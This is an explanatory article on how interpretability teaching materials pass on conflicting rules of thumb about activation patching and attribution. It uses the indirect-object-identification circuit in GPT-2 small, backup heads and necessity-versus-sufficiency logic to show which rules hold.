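# How contradictory rules of thumb spread through interpretability teaching materials

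## Background: tracing a behaviour inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which internal parts of a neural network produce a behaviour, and how. Newcomers learn its methods from online courses, software demos and tutorials, which sometimes contradict each other. *Week 5*, the causal methods page of a spring course on finding concepts inside neural networks (Northeastern University, 2026), describes gradient-based attribution as a technique that "estimates causal importance". In *Activation Patching*, a chapter of an online book, Tsugrii (2025) writes that attribution "shows correlation, not causation". The two statements conflict partly because "attribution" refers to more than one calculation, but a student who had read only those statements couldn't know that.

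Attribution scores every component of a model after a few runs, while testing the components one by one takes at least one run each. A newcomer therefore has to decide whether the attribution score is enough. A student who has been told to trust the score may report it as a finding, while one who has been told not to may spend days checking it or ignore it.

### From a sentence to a logit difference

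Most readers would complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Interpretability teachers still use it because it is small enough to study on free hardware. The model works on tokens, the fragments of text that make up its fixed vocabulary. The example splits into 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. Many names split into two or more tokens, and experimenters avoid those because a one-token answer is far easier to score.

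For each token, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers. The list starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its output, so the final list is the sum of the starting encoding and every layer's output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another by writing to it and reading from it.

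Each of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small has two parts. The first holds 12 attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it (its attention pattern), mixes what it reads from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream. If a head at the final "to" puts most of its weight on "Mary", it can carry that name to the position where the model predicts the next word. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies, so an experimenter can study each on its own. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, processes the information at each position separately.

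After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream at the final position and converts it into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a practice notebook for a software library, prints logits of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John" on a close variant of the running example. The gap between them, 2.74, is the logit difference. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so this gap should make "Mary" about fifteen times as likely as "John", which matches the printed probabilities of 70.07% and 4.54%.

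Researchers like the logit difference for two reasons. First, it isolates the choice between the two names by ignoring anything that raises both logits equally, such as information that the next word should be a person's name. Second, because the residual stream is a sum, the logit difference can be split into a separate contribution from each head and MLP layer if the final rescaling is held fixed. Practitioners call this calculation direct logit attribution. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise computing several measures and trust the logit difference most where they conflict. They also warn that it can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, even if the right answer's logit didn't rise. The logit difference also doesn't show whether some other word scores higher than both names.

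### The study behind the standard example

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley, set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". They named the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random one-token names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model favoured the indirect object over the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

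The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that changed the logits directly, then for heads that fed those heads, and so on towards the input. Their main tool was path patching, which replaces what one head sends along a chosen route while holding the other heads fixed. They proposed that the behaviour is produced by a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Overall, it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

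In the last step, three name mover heads attend from the final "to" back to "Mary" and copy the name towards the output. Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately by simulating what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Without the four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject), the name movers would copy "John" just as readily. These heads read from the second "John" and write a signal at the final position that turns the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. They rely on earlier heads that detect the repetition, namely duplicate token heads, and induction heads working with previous token heads. Another class, the negative name movers, makes the correct answer less likely, which Wang and colleagues speculated helps the model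 to hedge.

The researchers did not expect to find backup name movers. To check for copies they had missed, they disabled all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had changed their behaviour and compensated for the loss. They labelled eight of these heads as backups and guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

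To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The circuit did worse on a harder test, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. For some sets, the two diverged by up to 3.09, most of the original logit difference. The researchers also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are disabled.

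The names of the heads also need some care, because they summarise behaviour on one family of prompts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) rechecked a head from a later IOI analysis of a different model, Pythia-160M. Earlier researchers had described it as a previous token head. Over 150 passages of general text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

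IOI nevertheless became the usual place to start. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing it: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a literature to compare results with. It also reports an accuracy of about 80% for GPT-2 small, well below the 99.3% above, probably because a prediction can miss "Mary" without favouring "John". For a teacher, the existing answer matters most, because students can check their work against it. The TransformerLens notebook recovers the broad outline of the circuit with generic tools, and its author promises to "skimp on rigour". Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, lists IOI among the well-understood circuits, and Northeastern University's *Week 8* makes it the main case study. Many newcomers therefore form their idea of what an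 experiment proves on a task where other heads can take over from disabled ones.

### Removing a component and swapping its output

Ablation is the simplest intervention. The experimenter overwrites one component's output with something uninformative, runs the later layers as usual, and measures how the model's output changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual output as a constant input. They instead replaced the head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This method, called mean ablation, removes only what varies from sentence to sentence.

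The TransformerLens notebook applies zero ablation to the strongest name mover, head 9 in layer 9, at the final token. Before the intervention, the mean logit difference over eight prompts is 3.55, and direct logit attribution assigns 2.99 of it to this head. Subtracting that contribution would leave about 0.57, but the logit difference after ablation is 2.92. (The notebook's prose gives the result as 2.99, which is the head's attribution score, but the printed output is 2.92.) One negative name mover became much less negative and a backup head became more helpful, together making up most of the loss. The example is awkward for a student choosing between attribution and intervention, because the head does contribute 2.99 directly, yet removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.63.

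Activation patching replaces a component's output with the value it takes on another, carefully chosen input. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) describes it as a central experimental tool of the field. Newcomers may meet it under other names, among them causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. It needs a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs in some controlled way. arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models*, part of a study site that accompanies the ARENA interpretability exercises, pairs the running example with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now "Mary" is the repeated name and the model prefers "John". The procedure takes three runs:

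1. Run the clean prompt, save the internal values, and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the same quantity. It should now be negative.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the model's value with the saved clean one. Let the remaining layers run and record the result.

*PatchLens* (2026), a paper on presenting interpretability techniques to non-experts, uses the same three runs with landmarks in place of names. Copying clean values into the corrupted run is called denoising. Copying corrupted values into the clean run is called noising, and it can give a different result.

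Experimenters usually express the result as a fraction of the gap between the first two runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In the TransformerLens notebook, the clean average is 3.55 and the corrupted average is its opposite, −3.55, because the corrupted set contains the same eight prompts with the answers exchanged. If a patch raises the logit difference to 1.42, the recovery is (1.42 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 4.97 / 7.10 = 0.70, or 70%. A recovery of zero means that the patch left the corrupted score unchanged, and one means that it fully restored the clean score. The recovery is negative if the patch pushes the score further from the clean score, and greater than one if it pushes the score past it. When the clean and corrupted scores are close together, the denominator is small, so even a slight change in the patched score can change the recovery a lot.

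A middling score from the same formula is ambiguous. A patch could damage the model indiscriminately and leave the two names equally likely. The logit difference would then be zero, which is a recovery of 50% with these baselines. A patch that carried half of the relevant information might score the same. Heimersheim and Nanda raise this problem and recommend looking at the logits of the individual answers as well.

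Patching each layer and position in turn shows which ones matter to the output. In the notebook's version, the important position is the second occurrence of the subject's name in the early layers, then the final "to" from around layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are. These results depend on the pair of prompts. Both sentences here contain the same two names in the same opening positions, so the experiment finds components that track which name repeats but misses those that recognise names in general. A corrupted prompt with three new names would identify a wider set of components. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared ways of corrupting prompts and scoring outputs, and found that the choice could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

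### Rules of thumb and folklore

Practitioners can't recite all of these conditions each time they plan an experiment, so they pass on shorter advice. Here, a rule of thumb is a short statement about method that people use without restating the conditions under which it holds. One example is "Attribution is correlational." Heimersheim and Nanda offer several that they also call rules of thumb, such as starting with coarse patches of the residual stream and moving to finer ones later. They explain their reasons, but problems start when people repeat the advice without them.

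A rule of this kind can be useful even if it is false as a general statement. For example, attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of many patches at once. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calls it a "useful but flawed" exploratory technique and reports that the estimate is decent for small pieces, such as the output of a single head, but bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. The rule "attribution patching approximates activation patching" leaves out this difference, so it will help a student who is scanning heads for candidates but mislead one who applies it to the residual stream.

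Folklore is a belief that practitioners share and teach although no source establishes it in the form taught. A rule of thumb, by contrast, may have excellent support in the literature. The TransformerLens notebook contains a belief that could easily become folklore. It reports that disabling the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small wrecks the model's performance on almost anything, and suggests that the layer acts as an extension of the initial token encoding. The notebook presents this explanation as a "current best guess" with only suggestive evidence, and invites someone to investigate it properly. A teacher who repeated the explanation without saying it was a guess would be teaching folklore, even if the guess later turned out to be right.

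## What patching shows about necessary and sufficient components

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run, tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, which copies corrupted activations into the clean run, tests whether the activations it replaces are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the two directions of patching are not symmetric, and that neither result implies the other.

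### Exact definitions

Both words are shorthand, because the result of a patch depends on four choices: the set of components S that the experimenter patches, the pair of prompts, the metric, and the threshold at which a change counts. With the logit difference as the metric, the recovery fraction already introduced scores a denoising patch of S. Noising needs a matching score:

damage(S) = (clean − noised) / (clean − corrupted)

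Here "noised" is the logit difference when S takes its corrupted values in an otherwise clean run. At a threshold of, say, 90%, S is sufficient if its recovery is at least 90% and necessary if its damage is at least 90%. The numerator of the damage score is the metric in a normal run minus the metric after the intervention, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call the indirect effect in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*.

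The threshold alone can determine whether a component counts as necessary or sufficient. Suppose two heads each supply half of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores. Each head is then both necessary and sufficient at a threshold of 50%, but neither necessary nor sufficient at 90%.

It is easier to forget that the result depends on the prompts. A component that takes the same value in both runs has a damage score of zero, even if the model couldn't answer without it. In Heimersheim and Nanda's pair, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", this applies to any component that determines that the answer should be a country. Calling a head "sufficient" is a similarly limited claim, because the head relies on everything the corrupted run already does correctly to restore the behaviour.

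### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda show how the directions differ with a hypothetical circuit of three components, in which A and B feed C, and only C feeds the output. A and B are each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If C is an AND gate, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, whereas an OR gate needs only one.

| Run | A | B | Output of A AND B | Output of A OR B |
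|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 (no effect) | 1 (restored) |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 (no effect) | 1 (restored) |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 (broken) | 1 (no effect) |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 0 (broken) | 1 (no effect) |

Patching C has an effect in every case, so an experimenter who only denoises will find C but miss both inputs of the AND gate, and one who only noises will miss both inputs of the OR gate. (The guide's OR example has "denoising" in places where the logic requires noising.) Each input of the AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, and each input of the OR gate is sufficient but not necessary, so neither property implies the other.

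*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model, comparing activation patching with ablations that alter the model's weights. Whether a patch suffices and whether an ablation does harm depend on two quantities that are generally unrelated, and neither bounds the other. The reason is again redundancy. If several components each carry enough signal to flip the output, patching any one of them will flip it, no matter how many others could too.

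The table also shows that denoising A and noising B produce the same state, with A at 1 and B at 0, and differ only in the baseline they are compared with. In the AND circuit, that state outputs 0, which is the same as in the corrupted run but a complete loss compared with the clean run.

In simple cases, necessity and sufficiency are exactly related. If a group of components carries everything that differs between the prompts, and no component in the group feeds another, then denoising some of them is the same as noising the rest. A set of these components is therefore sufficient at 90% exactly when noising the others does at most 10% damage. The relation fails once one component feeds another, because the later one recomputes its output from a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs.

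Noising can therefore provide evidence of sufficiency, which the short rule obscures. To confirm a proposed circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising every component outside it, over a wide range of prompts, and checking that the behaviour survives. If it does, the outside components are unnecessary as a group and the circuit is sufficient. In a similar test that used average outputs instead of corrupted ones, the IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. A student who had learned only that "noising tests necessity" might take the 87% as evidence that the model needs each of the circuit's 26 heads, but this test doesn't measure that.

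Real components rarely switch cleanly between 0 and 1. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) added an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own amount. They proved that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates, assuming that each gate feeds the output directly. They then searched GPT-2 small on the IOI task with both methods, and labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did.

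To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. With AND gates, removing one did about as much harm as removing two. With OR gates, removing one hardly mattered, and with ADDER gates, removing two did much more harm than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. But the labels depend on the two searches returning similar numbers of connections. If the noising search returns more, it will include ADDER connections that the denoising search has dropped, and these will look like AND connections.

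### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

The gates above have only one step, but Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a made-up circuit with two steps, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer reads both words at that position and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random English words.

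Noising reveals the whole circuit, because corrupting any one of the encoding of "Nobel", the encoding of "Peace", the head's output or the neuron's output breaks the completion. All four are therefore necessary. Denoising one component at a time shows that only the neuron is sufficient. Restoring the head's output leaves the position with "Nobel" and a random word, so the neuron doesn't respond. Restoring "Peace" alone fails for the same reason. Restoring the neuron's output works because its clean value already reflects both words.

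A successful denoising patch on a late component doesn't show that earlier components are unimportant, because the late component computed its saved value in a run where everything before it was clean.

Which components count as necessary or sufficient depends on the corrupted prompt, even though the circuit stays the same. If the experimenter replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace", the encoding of "Peace" is the same in both runs. Restoring the head's output should then be sufficient, although it wasn't when both words were random. Noising the encoding of "Peace" would have no effect, so that encoding would no longer count as necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several corruptions like this to work out which component depends on which word.

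### Why a sufficient set can omit most of a circuit

Path patching changes only what one component sends to another. With it, the experimenter can restore the Nobel circuit by denoising two paths at once, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. When noising everything else, the experimenter has to leave three paths clean, these two and the one from the head to the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two restored paths a cross-section of the circuit, meaning that they cut across every route by which the relevant information reaches the output.

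For example, a circuit could have two chains, one in which A feeds B and B feeds C, and another in which D feeds E and E feeds F. The output requires both C and F. Restoring B and E together is sufficient, since C and F then recompute their clean values. A and D remain corrupted, but this doesn't affect the output because B and E already have their clean values.

The set {B, E} contains two of the six components. Any other pair with one member from each chain would also be sufficient, so there are nine sufficient pairs. Noising any one of the six components breaks the behaviour, so a researcher who drew the circuit from a single successful denoising experiment would leave out four necessary components.

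A sufficient set can also contain components that do nothing. Adding an irrelevant head to {B, E} leaves it sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest sufficient set. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at every position after any one layer always gives a recovery of 100%, because the later layers have no other input. This is true for any behaviour, so it doesn't show where the model computes this one.

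### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Noising can make an important component look dispensable if another takes over. When the IOI researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. By that measure the name movers aren't necessary, although they do most of the copying in a normal run.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a head and its backup as an OR gate. The comparison fits the main head better than the backup. If a backup head writes nothing while the name mover works, copying its clean output into the corrupted run restores nothing. Noising it in the clean run does no harm either, so patching it alone does not reveal it in either direction. The experimenter has to disable the name mover first and then look for heads that have changed, which is how the IOI researchers found their backups.

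In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much the later layers' direct contributions changed. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after they replaced an earlier one's output. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout, which the IOI researchers had suspected as the cause, can't explain the effect in general.

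McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated layers in the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this study when they estimate that if a component raises a logit by X, its backup makes up about 0.7X and the remaining 0.3X is usually still visible. But the 70% figure covers whole layers on one dataset, rather than just a backup head, and it combines two mechanisms. Later attention layers contributed more, while later MLP layers, which normally push down the leading answer, pushed it down less.

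The second mechanism involves no replacement, and it accounted for almost all of the response to ablating layer 23 of 32. The study also reports that the compensation for that layer explained 92% of the variation in later layers' contributions, which measures how predictable the response was, not how complete.

Self-repair varies widely between attention heads, and between tokens for the same head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single heads in several models, using ordinary text from training data. They measured self-repair as the drop in the correct token's logit predicted from the head's direct contribution, minus the observed drop. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Replacing a head's output sometimes improved the prediction. Rushing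 and Nanda describe the hypothesis that all late heads are repaired by 70% as "immediately falsified".

Part of this repair needs no other component to respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor that grows with its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the size of the effect. If r is the old scaling factor divided by the new one, then:

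change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and r is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate the average share due to scaling at around 30%, though they treat this as a rough figure because the ratios are very noisy.

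Students who learn on GPT-2 may meet a different kind of compensation in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, even when nobody intervenes. The strength of the correction depends on the size of the earlier layer's contribution. Ablating a layer in those five families should therefore also weaken the correction, making the layer's total effect look smaller than its direct effect.

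### Negative heads, symmetric prompts and unnatural activations

Some heads lower the score for the correct answer, which complicates the definitions of both necessity and sufficiency. Suppose four heads each add 1 to the logit difference and a fifth subtracts 1, for a total of 3, while the corrupted score is 0. Restoring three of the positive heads gives a recovery of 100%, although the set omits two of the five components. Restoring all four gives 133%, and adding the negative head brings recovery back down to 100%. A researcher who added components only while the score rose would never include the negative head. A test of necessity would also reject it, because noising it improves the score and so gives a damage of −33%.

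Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is to measure the KL divergence between the model's full output distributions before and after the patch. Deviations in either direction increase it, so omitting a negative head raises the divergence. However, it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

With symmetric prompt pairs, a wrecked model gets 50% recovery in denoising. Noising produces the same false positive, because wrecking the clean run also does 50% damage. A wrecked model would therefore pass both tests at a threshold of 50%.

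When the corrupted prompt uses three different names, neither of the original names has an advantage, so the corrupted logit difference is close to zero. A patch that wrecks the model then scores about 0% when denoising, which removes the false positive. When noising, however, it scores about 100% and looks like perfect evidence that the component is necessary.

A patch can also put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens, using an example of two neurons whose natural values fill a disc. If an experimenter takes the first neuron's value from a point on the right edge and the second's from a point on the top edge, the result lies about 1.4 radii from the centre, well outside the disc, even though each value is normal on its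 own. Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered activations for three common intervention methods and found a shift with each.

The shift is harmless to some claims, for example when the activations move in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. In other cases it can activate a pathway that the model doesn't use on real inputs and still produce the output the researcher expected. Such a patch would meet the definition of sufficiency but misrepresent how the model normally works. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this in synthetic examples, which show that the problem is possible but not how often it misleads people who study language models.

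The risk depends on the replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer matched prompts partly because these tend to disturb the model less than zero or mean ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation distorted the final scaling most, and suggest avoiding it or holding the scaling factor fixed.

### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

Philosophers had identified the difficulty with OR gates long before anyone patched a language model. Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most causal methods in interpretability rest on the counterfactual theory David Lewis set out in 1973. Under Lewis's definition, an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Noising tests the second condition.

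Mueller uses a standard counterexample. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle. It would still have broken if one of them hadn't thrown, so the breakage depends on neither throw, but it would be odd to conclude that neither was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it has the structure of an OR gate.

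Backup heads are closer to a second version, called preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Mueller writes that simple ablation would discover the first cause but not the second. In a network, ablation discovers the first component only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for its loss, because otherwise the output stays the same.

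Lewis accepted that something can be a cause without the effect depending on it, and extended his account to chains of dependence. But dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. In an example that Mueller credits to Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The hiker survives because of ducking, and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. A component in a network can likewise be necessary for an intermediate result without being necessary for the output.

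Whether a component counts as necessary depends on the metric. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. A previous study had identified a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but its circuit, which was based on the logit difference, didn't show how the model built that feature. Mueller used the feature's activation as the metric instead, and found features earlier in the model that the original metric had hidden. These detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

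It isn't clear how often exact overdetermination occurs. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 are suggestive, but backup heads could produce the same pattern. Researchers may still miss components with small effects, because they usually keep only those above some cut-off. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the cut-off will more often remove the components that store those kinds, and the resulting circuits will be biased as well as incomplete.

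Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are stricter about what patching can show. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they argue that patching identifies components sufficient to change the output, while necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input without them. In Heimersheim and Nanda's rule, a "sufficient" patch has to restore a specific behaviour, so a noising patch that breaks the model is sufficient only in Joshi et al.'s sense.

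Joshi and colleagues' demand for a counterfactual is easier to meet in a network than in most sciences, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one component altered and everything else controlled. The rerun shows the effect of that replacement value on that prompt, but not whether the replacement was the right one or whether the result holds for other prompts. As a practical step, they themselves recommend testing both directions.

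A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. It classified claims largely by their verbs, such as "encodes", so it measures how readers might take the wording and doesn't show that half the findings are wrong.

### Testing sets of components

Patching several components at once solves much of the problem. Noising A and B at once breaks the OR gate, so the set {A, B} is necessary even though neither member is. The same approach reveals a backup head once the experimenter has disabled the head it replaces. Mueller points out that preemption is easier to handle than simultaneous causes because the search can start from components that researchers have already found, which is not possible with simultaneous causes.

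Running single patches in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise, takes less compute and finds the inputs of a simple AND or OR gate, but it can fail when gates are nested. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both 1, or if D and E are both 1. Noising A alone has no effect because D and E still produce the output, and denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. The same is true of B, D and E, so eight single patches would find none of the four components. Denoising A and B together would restore the output, and noising A and D together would break it.

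Testing every combination is infeasible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets in total, before counting MLP layers, token positions or different prompts. Because a necessary set can include irrelevant members, the experimenter also has to remove each member of a larger set in turn and check whether the result still holds. Negative heads can make even this check misleading.

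Researchers therefore use searches that examine only some combinations. A greedy search, for example, removes one connection at a time and keeps the change if the output barely moves. In an OR gate, it will remove the first input it tries and then keep the second, so the order of the search determines which input appears in the circuit. Chen and colleagues ran searches from 30 random starting points and found that those using noising alone disagreed with one another more than those using both directions. For IOI circuits with 5,000 connections, the extra disagreement ranged from about 15 to about 510 connections, depending on the search algorithm. The circuits found using both directions were more complete but reproduced the model's output no better than those from noising alone, and Chen and colleagues accept that the benefit is so far mainly theoretical.

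Joint patching can also test whether one component's effect depends on the state of another. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* calculates how much single patches leave undetermined in an idealised case where one component's output is a linear function of another's. If the model's output may depend on two components through any polynomial up to degree three, single patches can fix only seven combinations of the ten coefficients. That leaves 30% of the space of possible polynomials unresolved, and the share rises to 71.4% with five components. Real models were less extreme, in that single patches carried some information about the possible interactions in all 185 runs on three language models. In 171 of those runs, however, the mean-square signal from the predicted interaction was over ten times larger when both components were patched.

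In the same study, the researchers then tested a connection in the IOI circuit, from an S-inhibition head to a name mover. They measured the effect of swapping the name mover's output between two fixed values, before and after changing the S-inhibition head. The effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and when they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the results met their preset limits in all eight sentence templates. For this pair of heads, the effect measured for one component stayed about the same when the other was changed. The researchers call the result exploratory because they couldn't determine how it compared with control heads.

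## Whether attribution is correlational

Patching changes something inside the model and measures the result, whereas attribution usually needs only one or two ordinary runs and some arithmetic. Many students learn to infer from this that attribution scores are only correlational. That is true of some methods taught alongside attribution, but false of most calculations called attribution. A student who believes it is likely to misread a disagreement between an attribution score and an ablation.

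### Linear probes, which are correlational

Correlational evidence comes from observing that two things vary together across many cases. In interpretability, the standard correlational method is the linear probe. To study refusal, for example, a researcher runs a model on many prompts, labels each by whether the model refused, and saves the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations. If the classifier also predicts refusal on new prompts, the layer carries information about refusal.

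However, the model may not use that information. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer could encode another concept that affects both the probed activations and the refusal. The probe would then succeed even if changing the probed activations had no effect on the refusal.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The first rung is associations (A correlates with B), the second is the effects of interventions (changing A changes B), and the third is counterfactuals about a single case (for this input, changing A would have changed B). Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. An accurate probe therefore shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

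### Four calculations with one name

Input attribution scores the parts of the prompt. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page from a research group at Northeastern University, gives the usual formulas. Saliency is the size of the gradient, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, where f is the output score and xᵢ is one of the numbers that encode the input. Input × gradient multiplies the gradient by xᵢ. Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as an encoding of all zeros, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

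IG(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ from x′ to x

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the input and the baseline. A different baseline can change the scores a lot.

A gradient measures how much f changes, per unit, when xᵢ moves slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. This is the effect of a very small intervention, not a correlation, though it may be a poor guide to the effect of a large change, such as deleting a word. The same course page also lists token ablation as an attribution method. Token ablation removes a token, reruns the model and records the drop in probability, so calling all input attribution correlational includes a method that intervenes directly.

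Some methods in this family fail a basic test. As Bau Lab recounts, Adebayo and colleagues compared several methods' maps for trained networks with their maps for networks with random weights. The maps from plain gradients and integrated gradients differed between the two, but those from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient, were similar. A map that barely changes when the weights are random can't be measuring what the trained weights do.

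The other three calculations concern the model's internals. They are direct logit attribution and attribution patching, both introduced earlier, and the attribution graph, a diagram of how learned features affect one another and the output for a single prompt.

| Calculation | What the score measures | Exact or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Sensitivity of the output to a small change in the input | Exact for very small changes |
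| Integrated gradients | Each input's share of the change from a baseline | Shares add up exactly, but depend on the baseline |
| Direct logit attribution | Direct effect of deleting a component's output | Exact if the final scale is frozen |
| Attribution patching | Total effect of a patch | First-order estimate |
| Attribution graph | Direct effects between features | Exact only within a simplified substitute for the model |
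| Linear probe (for comparison) | How well activations predict a label across prompts | An association |

### Deriving direct logit attribution

Write the final residual stream r, at the position where the model predicts the next word, as the sum of the starting encoding c₀ and each component's output:

r = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

To get from r to the logits, the model subtracts the mean of r's entries, divides by a scale s that grows with the size of r, applies fixed weights and biases, and takes the dot product with a fixed vector for each token. Every step except the division by s is linear, apart from constant terms. For the gap between "Mary" and "John", one can therefore combine the steps into a single direction d and a constant b:

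logit difference = (c₀·d + c₁·d + … + cₙ·d) / s + b

The score for component i is cᵢ·d / s. The constant b is not attributed to any component. In GPT-2 small, b favours "John" by about 1, according to the TransformerLens notebook. It cancels when the experimenter averages over pairs of prompts with the answers swapped.

Suppose the experimenter sets cᵢ to zero and holds s and every other component's output fixed. The sum loses only the term cᵢ·d / s, so the logit difference falls by exactly that amount, which is the direct effect of deleting the component's output. McGrath and colleagues derive the same result for whole layers. They also cover the case where another output replaces the original. The direct effect is then the difference between the two outputs' scores.

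The attribution calculation needs one prompt, one run and the model's weights. It does not compare samples, so it cannot be calculating a correlation.

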